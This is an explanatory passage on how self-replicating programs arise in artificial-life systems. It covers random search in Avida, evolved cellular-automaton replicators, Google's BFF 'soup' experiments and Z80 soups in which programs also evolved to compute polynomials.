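The rate for eight instructions is exact. There are 26 choices for each position, so the number of programs is 26^8, or 208,827,064,576, and

914 / 208,827,064,576 ≈ 4.4 × 10^−9

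or one replicator in about 228 million programs. A blind search that tests a million programs a second would take a little under four minutes, on average, to find its first. It could be unlucky, but after 684 million programs, or about eleven minutes, it would have a 95% chance of having found at least one. A replicator of this kind is very rare and also easy to find, because computers can test programs so quickly.

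It may seem odd that replicators are about 24 times as common among programs of 30 instructions as among programs of eight, when there are vastly more ways to get a longer program wrong. Adami and LaBar explain this with a string of letters that can replicate only if it contains the word "origins". The chance of that depends on getting seven letters right, however long the string is, and a longer string has more places where the word could appear. They measure how much of a program has to be right by its information content. If a fraction P of all programs replicate, then

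I = −log₂₆ P, so that P = 26^(−I)

This gives 5.9 for programs of eight instructions, 5.1 for 15 and 4.9 for 30. A replicator in Avida therefore needs the equivalent of only five or six correctly chosen instructions, and the rest can vary. The rate seems to fall again at 100 instructions, perhaps because a longer program is more likely to contain something that disrupts copying.

The longer replicators also copy themselves less exactly. In the original search, LaBar and colleagues found that all six replicators with eight instructions copied themselves exactly, but none of those with 15 or 30 did.

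All 914 of the shortest replicators contain the same three instructions, which allocate memory, copy one instruction, and divide. One of the most successful has eight instructions: allocate, copy, copy, test what was just copied, jump, divide, jump, and a marker.

C G and colleagues also found that the 914 replicators are clustered. Linking any two that differ in a single instruction gave 41 clusters, and the four largest contain nearly three quarters of the replicators. Only 20 replicators have no neighbour (a program one instruction away) that also replicates. An eight-instruction program has 200 neighbours, with 25 alternatives at each of eight positions, so for the other 894 replicators at least 1 in 200 single-instruction changes produces another replicator, compared with 1 in 228 million programs picked at random. Mutation can therefore turn one replicator into another far more easily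 than chance can produce the first.

An uneven supply of instructions can make a random program more likely to replicate. Rasmussen and colleagues had suspected that a biased mix of random instructions would have the same effect in Coreworld as adding MICE. Adami and LaBar tested the general idea in Avida by drawing instructions as often as they appeared in the 58 replicators of length 15. A billion programs drawn this way included 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many as before. They needed the 58 replicators to work out the mix, so the method could not have helped them find the first one. But the result shows that the rate of replicators among random programs depends on how often each instruction is drawn, and an environment that happened to supply the right instructions more often would produce replicators sooner.

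The rarity of replicators also affects which one becomes the ancestor of all later programs. C G and colleagues put ten copies of each of the 914 replicators into one population and ran the competition 200 times. The three that were fittest at the start together won 131 of the runs. The best copier tends to win if replicators arise often, but one that arises only once in a very long time has no competitors and becomes the ancestor whatever its traits. The choice of ancestor matters because the 914 fall into the same two classes as the longer random replicators, and when each one evolved separately, only one class evolved any of the logic functions that Avida rewards.

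### Replication found by an evolutionary algorithm

A search can also be guided. Lohn and Reggia's 1997 paper *Automatic Discovery of Self-Replicating Structures in Cellular Automata* used a genetic algorithm, a common type of evolutionary algorithm, to search for self-replication directly. The search used grids of cells in which a table of rules determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its four neighbours. Lohn and Reggia fixed a small starting structure, such as three cells labelled A, B and C, and used the algorithm to evolve a rule table under which that structure would copy itself.

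The obvious measure of success is the number of copies. It is useless at first, because almost every random table produces none, so all the candidates score zero and the algorithm has nothing to select. Lohn and Reggia therefore ran each table for 15 steps and combined three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- **Growth** rewarded tables that increased the supply of every kind of component. At each step a component scored 1 if its numbers rose, a half if they stayed level, and nothing if they fell.
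- **Relative position** rewarded components for having the same neighbours, on the same sides, as in the starting structure.
- **Isolated copies** rewarded complete copies surrounded by empty cells. If r is the largest number of these at any step, the score is 1 / (1 + e^(4 − r)).

In one successful run, the weights were 5% for growth, 75% for relative position and 20% for isolated copies. The growth score rose first, and the relative position score followed more slowly. Isolated copies began to multiply only around generation 150, after selection on the other two scores had brought the rules close to copying. With the three-cell structure, none of the 100 runs that rewarded only one score produced a self-replicator, whichever score it was. The EQU experiment in Avida likewise had no successes when only the final result was rewarded.

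Lohn and Reggia ran the algorithm 100 times for each size of structure, with up to 2,000 generations of 100 rule tables in each run. They also compared the standard grid, where a cell responds to the direction its neighbours face, with a simplified one where it responds only to their type. The simplification cuts the table for three components from 14,787 rules to 838.

| Components in the structure | Successful runs, simplified grid | Successful runs, standard grid |
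|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| 3 | 22 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| 4 | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Random search never succeeded in comparable trials. The experiments with four components were too few for the results to be statistically significant, and each took about a week on 40 processors. The structures also replicated in ways that human designers had not used. For example, they moved across the grid as they copied themselves, and some left debris that formed new structures.

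An evolutionary algorithm produced the rules that made the structure replicate here, but Lohn and Reggia chose the structure and defined what counted as progress towards copying it. They also checked the highest-scoring rule tables by hand, because a table could score well by copying in a trivial way. A structure of three cells has little room for machinery of its own, so most of what is needed to copy it is in the 838 rules. The algorithm therefore found rules under which a chosen structure replicates, whereas the searches in Avida kept the rules fixed and looked for programs that could copy themselves.

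### How the language sets the odds

The length of the shortest replicator gives a rough idea of how long a blind search will take. If a language has k instructions and m of its programs of length n are replicators, the chance that a random program of that length is a replicator is m / k^n. In Avida, k is 26, so each additional instruction that had to be right would make the search 26 times as long. If there were still only 914 shortest replicators, the four-minute search would take about 43 hours if they had ten instructions instead of eight, and more than three years if they had twelve.

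People determine how often self-copying programs turn up when they design the language. If one of Avida's instructions copied the whole program, an extreme case that Adami and LaBar mention, about 27% of all eight-instruction programs would contain it. Without the divide instruction, Avida would have no replicators at all. LaBar and colleagues note that Avida's instruction set has changed since 1993, and that random search seems able to find replicators under the current one. Cotler and colleagues constructed a row of cells in which no amount of searching would find a non-trivial replicator.

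A rate such as 1 in 228 million applies to Avida's language and is a poor guide to how often replicators would turn up in another language or in an ordinary computer's machine code. It also applies only to programs that a researcher generates whole and tests one at a time. Where random programs can rewrite each other, as in Google's experiments with a language called BFF, a replicator can also form in stages, so the rate from random sampling doesn't predict how long one will take to appear.

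## Self-copying programs that arose from random code at Google

In 2024, a team from Google and the University of Chicago filled a simulated memory with random bytes and let short stretches of it run together in pairs (Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Jyrki Alakuijala, James Evans and colleagues, *Computational Life*, 2024). In many runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over the whole memory. Nobody had written them, and nothing in the set-up rewarded copying. In July 2026, a second Google paper, with two of the same authors, corrected part of the explanation. It found that random sampling, with well-chosen odds for each byte, finds such programs faster than running the experiment does. But sampling does not let programs overwrite each other, which self-copying programs must do to spread.

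### A language in which programs rewrite themselves

Most of the experiments used BFF, a variant of Brainfuck, which the Swiss student Urban Müller designed in 1993 as an extremely small programming language. An ordinary Brainfuck program works on a separate strip of data and cannot touch its own text. In BFF, the program and its data share one strip of bytes, the tape, so a running program can read and change itself. Two markers, or heads, point to positions on the tape. BFF has ten instructions:

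| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` and `>` | move the first head one byte left or right |
| `{` and `}` | move the second head one byte left or right |
| `-` and `+` | subtract 1 from the byte under the first head, or add 1 to it |
| `.` | copy the byte under the first head to the second head's position |
| `,` | copy the byte under the second head to the first head's position |
| `[` | if the byte under the first head is zero, jump forwards to the matching `]` |
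| `]` | if the byte under the first head is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the interpreter skips the rest. A random 64-byte program therefore contains 2.5 instructions on average (64 × 10/256) and usually does nothing interesting.

The experiment starts with 131,072 of these random programs, about 8.4 million bytes in all. Such a population, whose members meet, run together and overwrite one another, is known as a soup. Each interaction has three steps:

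1. The simulator picks two programs at random and joins them end to end, making a tape of 128 bytes.
2. It runs this tape from the first byte. The run stops at the end of the tape, at a bracket with no partner, or after 8,192 steps.
3. It cuts the tape in the middle and returns both halves to the soup, whatever they now contain.

Each round of pairings is called an epoch. Random mutations also occasionally change a byte. The simulator never adds or deletes a program, so a program can become more common only by overwriting others. The simulator also never scores programs, so it has no fitness measure, which an evolutionary algorithm needs.

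### A replicator that copies itself backwards

One replicator in *Computational Life* begins with eight instructions and ends with the same eight in reverse order. With spaces added for legibility, the two ends are:

`[ [ { . > ] - ]` and `] - ] > . { [ [`

The bytes between them are filler. Suppose this program comes first in a pair. Number the joined tape from 0 to 127, so that the replicator occupies positions 0 to 63 and its partner 64 to 127. Both heads start at 0. The opening brackets find a byte there that is not zero, so the interpreter enters the inner loop. The instruction `{` moves the second head left, off the start of the tape, which brings it round to the far end at 127. Then `.` copies byte 0 to position 127, `>` moves the first head on to 1, and `]` jumps back to repeat the loop. The first passes go like this:

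| Pass | Copied from position | Byte copied | Copied to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | `[` | 127 |
| 2 | 1 | `[` | 126 |
| 3 | 2 | `{` | 125 |
| 4 | 3 | `.` | 124 |
| 5 | 4 | `>` | 123 |
| 64 | 63 | `[` | 64 |

Each pass of the loop copies the byte at position k to position 127 − k. After 64 passes, the partner's half holds the whole replicator written backwards. Because the code at the two ends is a palindrome, the backward copy works just as the original does. Over the next 64 passes, the loop copies the new program back over the old one, again in reverse, which leaves every byte unchanged. The loop repeats until it reaches the step limit.

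The remaining instructions, `-` and the outer bracket, handle zeros in the filler. A zero under the first head ends the inner loop early. The `-` then changes the zero to 255, because byte values wrap around, and the outer bracket makes the interpreter jump back and resume copying.

All of this depends on the replicator coming first. If it comes second and the interpreter reaches its code, the heads are usually still near the start of the partner, so the loop copies the partner backwards over the replicator. A lone replicator in a fresh soup can easily destroy itself this way.

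### Detecting a takeover

In 2024 the team had no reliable way to test whether a given program was a replicator. They looked instead for a takeover, the moment when copies of one replicator come to fill most of the soup. Their measure, high-order entropy, is the difference between two numbers:

high-order entropy = Shannon entropy per byte − compressed size in bits per byte

The first number, the Shannon entropy, depends only on how often each byte value occurs. The second comes from an ordinary compression program and also reflects order and repetition. In a random soup, both are close to 8 bits, so the difference is about zero. If copies of a single program with 64 different bytes fill the soup, the Shannon entropy is 6 bits (log₂ 64), but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the difference is nearly 6. A soup containing one byte value repeated millions of times would also compress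 to almost nothing, but its Shannon entropy would be zero, so the difference would be about zero and would not indicate a takeover.

The team also gave every byte a token recording where and when it originated, and a program that copies a byte copies its token too. All 8.4 million tokens differ at the start. During a takeover, the number of distinct tokens falls sharply because copies of a few bytes replace almost everything else. Researchers can trace the surviving tokens back to the program that started the takeover.

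Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter from a book by Agüera y Arcas, describes what such tracing reveals before a takeover in a version of BFF with seven instructions. Occasionally an instruction writes another instruction by chance. Only instructions can write, so code gradually becomes more common. Short fragments then start to copy themselves or each other, often into the wrong place, and overwrite one another. This chaotic phase ends when one of them copies a whole tape. In a run that Agüera y Arcas describes in Nautilus, imperfect replicators began competing after about 2 million interactions, and a program that copied the whole tape emerged after about 5.6 million.

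### Where the replicators came from

Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. If every program takes part in one interaction per epoch, 16,000 epochs amount to about a billion interactions.

Most replicators must form during a run rather than being present among the random programs at the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that only 3 in 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 epochs. When they planted one working replicator in the soup, the figure rose to 22%. If most starting soups had contained a replicator, the unplanted runs would have come much closer to that. The 22% figure also shows that a working replicator usually fails to establish itself, so a soup may produce several before one takes over.

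Mutation wasn't necessary either. With mutation switched off and the pairings fixed in advance, about half of the runs still ended in a takeover. The starting bytes were the only source of randomness in those runs, and all later changes came from programs rewriting themselves and each other.

Agüera y Arcas concluded that the soup builds replicators in stages. In a 2025 conference talk, which appeared as Machine Learning Street Talk's *Evolution "Doesn't Need" Mutation* (2026), he supported this with the timing of takeovers in the seven-instruction version. Takeovers clustered between roughly 1 million and 7 million interactions, as expected if about 12 events have to happen one after another. If a takeover needed only one event, equally likely at every moment, the shortest waits would be the most common. But the time to takeover includes the time a replicator needs to spread and the failures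 of earlier ones, so it can't be used to work out how many of the 12 events come before the first replicator.

### What happened after a takeover

The programs kept changing after they had taken over. In a run that Agüera y Arcas showed in the talk, the average interaction rose from 2 operations at the start to 1,374 at the end. A copying loop needs only a handful of instructions, but in many programs instructions came to fill most of the 64 bytes. According to Antikythera, this is partly because spare copies of the copying code protect a program against mutation. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*, by the Google researcher Fischbacher (2025), describes a run in the 2024 paper in which something like a disease spread through the replicators, which then evolved a kind of immunity.

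Outside researchers disagreed about how significant this result is. PC Gamer's *Google claims it's been able to simulate 'self-replicating' digital life* reports comments that two of them made to New Scientist. The computer scientist Susan Stepney called the experiments "a great achievement". Richard Watson, who studies evolution as a form of computation, accepted that complexity rises after replicators appear, but said "it's not clear that it 'takes off' in an interesting way". Watson's doubt is reasonable, because a program that executes more instructions or protects itself better has not necessarily acquired a new ability, and a 64-byte tape leaves little room for one. The 2024 paper is important more for how its replicators arose than for what they later became.

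### Other languages, and one where it failed

Replicators also arose in a version of Forth, a language whose instructions work on a stack of numbers, and in the machine code of the Zilog Z80, a microprocessor from 1976. The Z80 programs sat on a grid of 200 by 200 cells and interacted only with their neighbours, so each new type of replicator spread as a visible wave. The first replicators copied themselves using the chip's stack, and later ones used its instructions for copying blocks of memory. Cicala and colleagues have since evolved Z80 replicators that also solve mathematical tasks.

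The Z80 result matters because the processor's instruction set was not designed for artificial life. Ray had avoided ordinary machine code because he thought it too brittle to evolve. Random Z80 code still produced replicators, although the researchers built the grid, fixed the programs' length and joined them for each run.

By contrast, no replicator arose in the team's runs with SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. Given enough memory, SUBLEQ can carry out any computation. A person can write a replicator in it, and a planted one can take over the soup. But the shortest known SUBLEQ replicator is 60 bytes long. Other 60-byte programs may also work, so nobody knows the odds of one arising by chance. Even if only 20 of the 60 bytes had to be right, a random program would succeed about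 once in 256^20 tries, or about 10^48.

This makes the broadest reading of the BFF results hard to accept. According to Antikythera, the simulations suggest that life arises spontaneously whenever conditions permit, and that this takes little more than an environment that supports computation, some randomness and enough time. SUBLEQ supports computation and its soup started from random bytes, so the only condition it could have lacked is time, and "enough time" could be far longer than any computer will run. The row of cells that Cotler and colleagues constructed is even harder to reconcile with the claim, because no amount of time would be enough. The notes that Machine Learning Street Talk published with the recording of the talk include the same objection about SUBLEQ, and add that nobody has a general theory of which systems allow the transition.

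### A direct test for replicators

High-order entropy reveals a replicator only after it has spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that can identify a single replicator as soon as it appears. Luca Versari and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote both papers.

The test puts the program first on a tape, fills the other half with random bytes, and runs the tape. Whatever is now in the second half then takes the first position on a new tape, with fresh random bytes beside it. The test does this five times, so each run after the first depends on the offspring of the one before. It then repeats the whole chain until there are nine final tapes, each with a different history of random partners, and scores them in three steps:

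1. In the first halves, it counts the positions where at least three of the nine tapes match the original program.
2. In the second halves, it counts the positions where at least three of the nine tapes agree with each other.
3. It takes the lower of the two counts as the score, which can range from 0 to 64.

A program with a score of 48 or more counts as a self-replicator. The threshold is 48 rather than 64 because a replicator may leave some unimportant bytes of its partner in place. Knierim and colleagues found similar results with any threshold above about 20. Nine random tapes would score close to zero, because the chance that at least three of them have the same byte at a given position is only about 84/256², or 0.13%.

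Running the chain five times also detects replicators that write themselves backwards. The second program in the chain is reversed, but the third and fifth are the right way round, and the test compares the fifth with the original. An even number of runs would miss these replicators unless they were palindromes.

A program that is not a true replicator can still pass the test. Knierim and colleagues describe one with a four-byte copying loop and a filler of two alternating values. Each copy is shifted by two positions. The shift leaves the filler's pattern unchanged, so 56 bytes still match, but after enough generations the loop wraps around the end of the tape and breaks. They say non-replicators seldom pass.

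### Random sampling against the running soup

This test let Knierim and colleagues compare methods of finding a replicator by counting how many programs each method tested before finding one. They mainly used a BFF variant that has one copying instruction and automatically moves the reading head after each copy.

In 100 runs of the soup, the first replicator took 2.5 million interactions on average. Each interaction can change two programs, so that makes 5 million programs tested. Knierim and colleagues then dispensed with the soup. They generated random 64-byte programs one at a time and tested each, using four different sets of odds for choosing the bytes:

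| How the programs arose | Programs tested per replicator found | Compared with the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5 million | – |
| All 256 byte values equally likely | 29 million | 5.8 times as many |
| Byte values as frequent as in the soup's own writing shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 2.9 times fewer |
| Half instructions, half other bytes | 450,000 | 11 times fewer |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 53 times fewer |

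The comparisons in the last column are ratios of the counts. For the bottom row, Knierim and colleagues give a factor of about 25, which matches the soup's 2.5 million interactions. Using its 5 million tested programs, the same unit as in the other rows, the factor is about 50.

The value 64 helps because it makes the two heads more likely to start 64 positions apart. When they do, they point to the same place in the two programs, and a simple loop copies everything into the right position.

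The soup does beat sampling when all byte values are equally likely, and the third row suggests why. Programs drawn with the soup's own byte frequencies replicate 17 times as often as uniformly random ones, even though this sampling discards the order in which the soup has arranged its bytes. Much of the soup's advantage seems to come from making instructions more common. People can do that more simply by making each sampled byte an instruction half the time. Adami and LaBar had found the same kind of effect in Avida.

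The uniform rate also shows how easy a BFF replicator is to hit. By the measure that Adami and LaBar used for Avida, one success in 29 million corresponds to

−log₂₅₆ (1/29,000,000) ≈ 3.1

or about three correctly chosen bytes. At that rate, roughly one in 220 soups of 131,072 random programs would contain a replicator at the start. This is in line with the rarity of early takeovers in 2024, though the variants differ, so the agreement may be partly luck.

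### When random changes are as small as the soup's

Sampling a new program changes every byte, while before a takeover, each interaction in the soup changes only about 1% to 2% of them. For a fairer comparison, Knierim and colleagues started with random programs and repeatedly gave each byte a small chance of being redrawn, testing all the programs after every step but never letting them interact. The table gives the number of programs tested per replicator found, in millions. The soup's figure is 5 million.

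| Chance of redrawing each byte | All values equally likely | Soup's own frequencies | Half instructions | Half instructions or 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 950 | 35 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 440 | 19 | 4.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.52 |

All the figures are worse than for fresh sampling, partly because many tests repeat earlier ones. At a mutation rate of 1 in 200, about 73% of programs are unchanged after a step.

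Knierim and colleagues conclude that the soup is no better at finding replicators than their simple random process. That holds for the last column at every rate and for the column before it at the two higher rates, but not for the others. When random changes are as small as the soup's and use the same byte frequencies, the soup needs between a seventh and a half as many tests as the random process. So interaction contributes modestly, beyond providing a better supply of instructions. A person who knows which bytes are instructions can more than make up for that contribution by making those bytes more likely.

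Knierim and colleagues compare the better odds to a soup enriched with the precursors of life. The comparison is fair, but on a computer a person has to enrich the soup. Choosing half instructions requires knowledge of the language, and adding the value 64 also requires knowledge of the tape length. Nobody wrote the replicators found in these searches, but people gave more help than they did with the uniform soup.

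### Blocking the build-up of larger pieces

The claim that replicators form in stages had also rested on a more direct experiment. In his talk, Agüera y Arcas described tracing how copied stretches of bytes combine into longer ones. He called all such stretches replicators, even single bytes, a much looser use of the word than usual. Each combination has a family tree, and he had the simulator cancel any interaction that would make the tree deeper than a set limit. With a limit of 24, the simulator cancelled only about one interaction in 1,000, but self-copying programs did not take over. He presented this as proof that complex programs arise through symbiogenesis, the biologists' term for separate organisms merging into a new one.

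Knierim and colleagues repeated the experiment with the direct test, limiting either the depth or the width of mergers. They define a merger as the copying of two or more neighbouring bytes that no earlier step had copied together. Its depth is its place in the tree of earlier mergers, and its width is the number of different pieces that went into it. Replicators still appeared, and took only somewhat longer even with a limit as low as 2, but the limits stopped them from spreading.

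In the most extreme setting, programs could not copy bytes and could change them only by adding or subtracting 1. Replicators were much rarer, but after 50 million epochs, 40% of runs had produced one. These replicators could not copy themselves in the soup. The detector identified them by running them separately, with copying allowed.

The earlier experiment had therefore interfered with the spread of replicators, and because none took over, it seemed that none had formed. This removes the main evidence that BFF replicators have to be assembled from smaller ones. They may still often form that way in an ordinary soup, as the traces of individual bytes suggest. Knierim and colleagues still think that real organisms gain a lot from combining genetic material, but they no longer think interaction in BFF is a good model of that process.

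The 2026 paper leaves intact the main 2024 result that self-replicators arise from random bytes and take over without anyone scoring them. Takeover requires interaction, because a program that changes in isolation cannot spread to others. The two papers' figures can't be compared directly, because the 2024 figures are for takeovers in a ten-instruction language and the 2026 figures are for first appearances, mostly in a variant with a simpler copying mechanism. In a soup of 131,072 programs, 2.5 million interactions would take about 38 epochs, whereas most of the 2024 runs had no takeover after 16,000 epochs. Part of that gap must come from the change of language and part from replicators that appeared and died out, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

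### The five questions for BFF

Nobody wrote the first replicator in BFF, except in the runs where the team inserted one. The first replicators in Amoeba and in the random searches in Avida also had no human author, but a person wrote Tierra's.

A loop in the program copies it one byte at a time, and breaking the loop stops the copying. Copying is easier than in Tierra, where Ray's ancestor had to measure itself and request memory. A BFF replicator does neither, because the simulator fixes the length of every program and places the next one to overwrite directly beside it. According to the notes from Machine Learning Street Talk, a well-known list of open problems in artificial life includes creating organisms whose boundaries arise from their own activity, but the boundaries in BFF are fixed by design.

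Variation comes from the random starting bytes, from programs rewriting themselves and each other, and, in some runs, from mutation. Self-copying programs also arose in runs without mutation, so the first two sources are enough to produce them.

Selection comes from competition for a fixed number of places. Programs that overwrite others become more common, and those that cannot are eventually overwritten. This outcome depends on the simulation's rules. In BFF, overwriting a program takes no energy and no reverse process brings the old program back, so one replicator can eliminate the rest. An example from Fischbacher shows how real chemistry can differ. Building blocks join in pairs to make either left-handed or right-handed pieces, and each piece serves as a mould for more of its own kind. If the pieces can also come apart, the mixture ends with equal numbers of both, even after a few left-handed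 pieces are added, because a catalyst speeds up a reaction without changing the final balance.

The researchers supplied the machine and its rules, which handle much of the computation. To carry out a single `]`, the interpreter must search back along the tape, keeping count of the brackets it passes, until it finds the matching one. Fischbacher considers this nearly impossible for a simple chemical machine. The replicator's loop can be a few bytes long because the interpreter does this search every time the loop repeats.

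## Programs that evolved to copy themselves and solve problems

The replicators in BFF only copied themselves, and nothing in the soup favoured a program that did anything else. In July 2026, Cicala and colleagues at Google described a soup in which programs could also benefit from doing arithmetic. Avida had long rewarded computation, but it usually started from a hand-written replicator. In the new soup, copying and arithmetic both had to arise from random bytes and fit into a 32-byte program.

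### What a correct answer earns

The experiment starts with 524,288 random programs in the machine code of the Z80 processor, arranged on a grid of 512 by 1,024 cells. The grid is divided into 32 niches of 128 by 128 cells, each with its own polynomial to compute. Eighteen of the polynomials are linear (such as 2n), ten are quadratic and four are cubic. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program has to compute n² by repeated addition.

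Each interaction has four steps:

1. The simulator picks a program and a partner, usually a neighbour. In the standard set-up, 5% of partners come from anywhere on the grid.
2. It tests the first program alone. It puts a number from 0 to 15 in the register called D, runs the program for up to 512 instructions, and reads the answer from the register called E. It does this with three different numbers, and the program passes if all three answers are right. (Registers hold one byte, so answers count modulo 256.)
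3. If the program fails, it has a 30% chance of going on to meet its partner. If it passes, the chance is close to 100%.
4. In a meeting, the simulator joins the two programs into a 64-byte memory, sets D to zero, runs the first program, and cuts the memory in half again.

Each program also has a 1 in 64 chance per round of having one of its bytes replaced by a random byte. A run lasts a million rounds.

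Solving the task can help a program spread only if the program also copies itself. One that solves the task but cannot copy itself gets more chances to run beside a neighbour, but a neighbour eventually overwrites it. A replicator that gets every answer wrong still spreads, at about a third of the rate of one that gets them right.

A program can pass a test without solving the whole task. One that gives the right answer for only 8 of the 16 possible numbers passes one test in ten, so partial solutions also gain a little. Cicala and colleagues counted a task as solved only when at least 10% of the programs in its niche were right for all 16 numbers.

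### Two ways to copy 32 bytes

The first replicators to spread were long chains of load and push instructions. One consists of the hexadecimal bytes 01 C5 repeated 16 times. On the Z80, 01 loads the next two bytes into a register pair, and C5 pushes that pair onto the stack. The stack starts at the far end of the memory, in the partner's half, and grows backwards. So the program loads a piece of its own pattern, writes it into the partner, and repeats. Every four bytes of code write two bytes, and the processor continues into the code it has just written until the pattern fills the partner.

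*Life in Z80* traces how a similar chain began. Code that was not yet a replicator kept writing the same push-and-load pair onto the stack until it overwrote an instruction it needed. The processor then continued into the bytes already written and executed them. These bytes first pushed two zeros, then loaded a copy of their own pair and pushed that, and from then on the chain extended itself.

A chain of this kind uses all 32 bytes for copying, which leaves no room for anything else. The other kind of replicator uses the Z80's block-copy instruction, which copies a block of memory from one address to another. This takes only four bytes. Two set the destination to position 32, where the partner begins, and two call the block copy. The remaining 28 bytes can contain anything, and the instruction copies them too. Like the copier in von Neumann's scheme, it lets a program pass on code unrelated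 to copying.

Such a short program works only because Zilog's engineers gave the Z80 a block-copy instruction and the simulator sets the source address to zero before each run.

Block copying displaced the chains. The same thing had happened in the Z80 soup in *Computational Life*, which had no tasks, so the arithmetic tasks cannot be the only reason. Resistance to mutation is probably another. A random change to the block-copy program misses its four working bytes 28 times out of 32, so at least a third of such programs should still copy themselves after eight changes. Cicala and colleagues ran 100 trials of each type with one, four and eight changes, and the block-copy program survived significantly more often than the chain in all three cases.

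Cicala and colleagues compared 100 runs with the test and 100 without it. Compact replicators took over sooner when arithmetic was rewarded, because only they had space for it. The team then disabled every copying instruction in the block-copy family except one, which copies a single byte and does not repeat. Programs evolved their own loop around this instruction. The version used in the team's mutation trials takes 11 bytes and ranked between the chain and the block copy in robustness.

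### Programs that skipped copying during the test

Cicala and colleagues also made slow programs pay for their time. If a program takes k instructions on average to finish the test, its chance of a meeting after passing is

1 − C × k/512

where C is the size of the penalty, normally 0.3. A correct program that uses all 512 instructions then has a 70% chance of a meeting, and one that halts after 25 has a chance of nearly 99%. In 800 runs with C between 0 and 0.7, programs ran for fewer instructions where the penalty was higher (a rank correlation of −0.61).

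The penalty applies only to the test. Copying is useless there because the simulator discards whatever the program writes into the empty second half, so a program does best if it copies itself only in meetings. Some programs came to do this by using register D, which is zero in every meeting but non-zero in 15 out of 16 tests. They halted when D was non-zero and otherwise kept running. These programs remained a minority at every level of penalty, though they became somewhat more common as the penalty rose (a correlation of 0.21).

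One program for n² copies itself only in a meeting, not during the test, by using the same bytes in two ways. Z80 instructions vary in length, so what the bytes mean can depend on where the processor starts reading. During the test, the processor reads the bytes ED 4B ED B0 as a single instruction that loads a number from memory, and then it computes n². In a meeting, the zero in D triggers a jump to the second byte, 4B, which sets the number of bytes to copy. The next two bytes, ED B0, are the block-copy instruction. This program takes about 26 instructions on average to compute n², while a program for the much easier 2n takes 55 because the 2n program also copies itself during the test.

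Skipping the copy saves 32 to 46 instructions. With the normal penalty, that raises the chance of a meeting by less than three percentage points, which was apparently enough for selection to act on. The Avida programs that stopped replicating under test escaped deletion by doing so. These programs benefit only by avoiding wasted work, since the simulator checks their answers and does not delete them for replicating.

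### Easy tasks as stepping stones

Exchange between niches strongly affected which tasks the programs solved. When all partners came from the same niche, no population solved anything beyond the linear tasks. With 5% of partners drawn from the whole grid, runs solved significantly more tasks than with none or 50%. A program that had solved an easy task could copy itself into a niche with a harder one, where mutation could adapt it. Too much exchange probably hurts because newcomers overwrite local solutions before those solutions can spread.

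Small population size did not explain the isolated niches' limited success. Cicala and colleagues gave the entire grid to one task at a time, providing 32 times as many programs as a niche had. Across all these runs, the populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. The team also replaced pass or fail with a graded score, so that a program with a closer answer had a better chance of a meeting. This made no significant difference, with or without the niches. A program whose output is numerically close to n³ may contain none of the loops needed to compute it, whereas a program for n² already has one of them.

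The team then used 2,000 runs to trace which niches the successful programs had come from. The most common path to the cubic tasks began with 2n and continued through n² + n and 2n² + n. On the Z80, n² + n can come before n², although a person would probably put n² first. One evolved program for n² computes n(n + 1) by addition and then subtracts n.

Cicala and colleagues tested whether the order mattered by giving the whole grid one task at a time and moving on once any program had solved it. The sequence taken from the programs' ancestry led to more success on quadratic and cubic tasks than a hand-designed one that began n, n², n³. This is good evidence that the stepping stones were useful, though the better sequence drew on the results of 2,000 earlier runs. People had also chosen all 32 polynomials, and evolution found a route through that set, as it had found routes to EQU in Avida.

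### The price of self-made copying

For comparison, Cicala and colleagues ran a version in which programs did not have to copy themselves. In a meeting, the simulator simply replaced the partner with an exact copy of the first program. They ran each version 2,000 times:

| Tasks | Runs that solved them, evolved copying | Runs that solved them, built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | large majority | large majority |
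| 10 quadratic | about 50–60% | more than 96% on average |
| 4 cubic | 3.8–7.0%, depending on the task | 21.0–30.8%, depending on the task |

Having programs copy themselves made little difference on easy tasks, but it nearly halved success on the quadratic ones and cut success on the cubic ones to about a fifth.

Examples from the two versions show some of the cost. The table counts the bytes up to the instruction that halts the program, and the average number of instructions executed in a test:

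| Polynomial | Bytes, evolved copying | Bytes, built-in copying | Instructions, evolved copying | Instructions, built-in copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n + 1 | 9 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| 2n | 12 | 6 | 55 | 5 |
| n² | 25 | 9 | 26 | 23 |
| n³ | 27 | 19 | 92 | 48 |

Copying code typically takes up about six of a program's 32 bytes, and a mutation there can leave the program unable to reproduce. With built-in copying, those bytes are free for other uses, and the simulator copies even a badly damaged program perfectly. Cicala and colleagues attribute the gap to these two advantages. The built-in version also discards any changes a program makes to itself during the test, whereas in the main experiment those changes persist and could damage the program. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of all three differences but not how much each contributes.

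With evolved copying, however, solutions to a given task descended from a wider range of other tasks than they did with built-in copying. Cicala and colleagues do not claim that this variety made the programs more capable, and the success rates rule that out for these tasks. If the only goal is to produce programs that compute polynomials, building the copying in works better.

Sometimes, though, the copy became part of the calculation. The n³ program in the table runs a loop that alternates between its own code and the identical code it has just written into the second half of the memory. A more elaborate case comes from an extra experiment with 64 niches and polynomials up to the sixth degree, in which a 32-byte program evolved that computes n⁶ + n² + n. Calculating each power separately would need more storage than the program has. Instead, it uses the factorization

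n⁶ + n² + n = n(1 + n(1 + n⁴))

The program starts with n and multiplies by n five times, adding 1 after the third and fourth multiplications. This technique is called Horner's method. The program controls the order of these steps by reading bytes from its new copy as addresses to jump to, so the calculation depends on the copying. When the team changed one byte by hand, the program performed 13 multiplications and computed a polynomial of degree 14.

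### Tasks that take two programs

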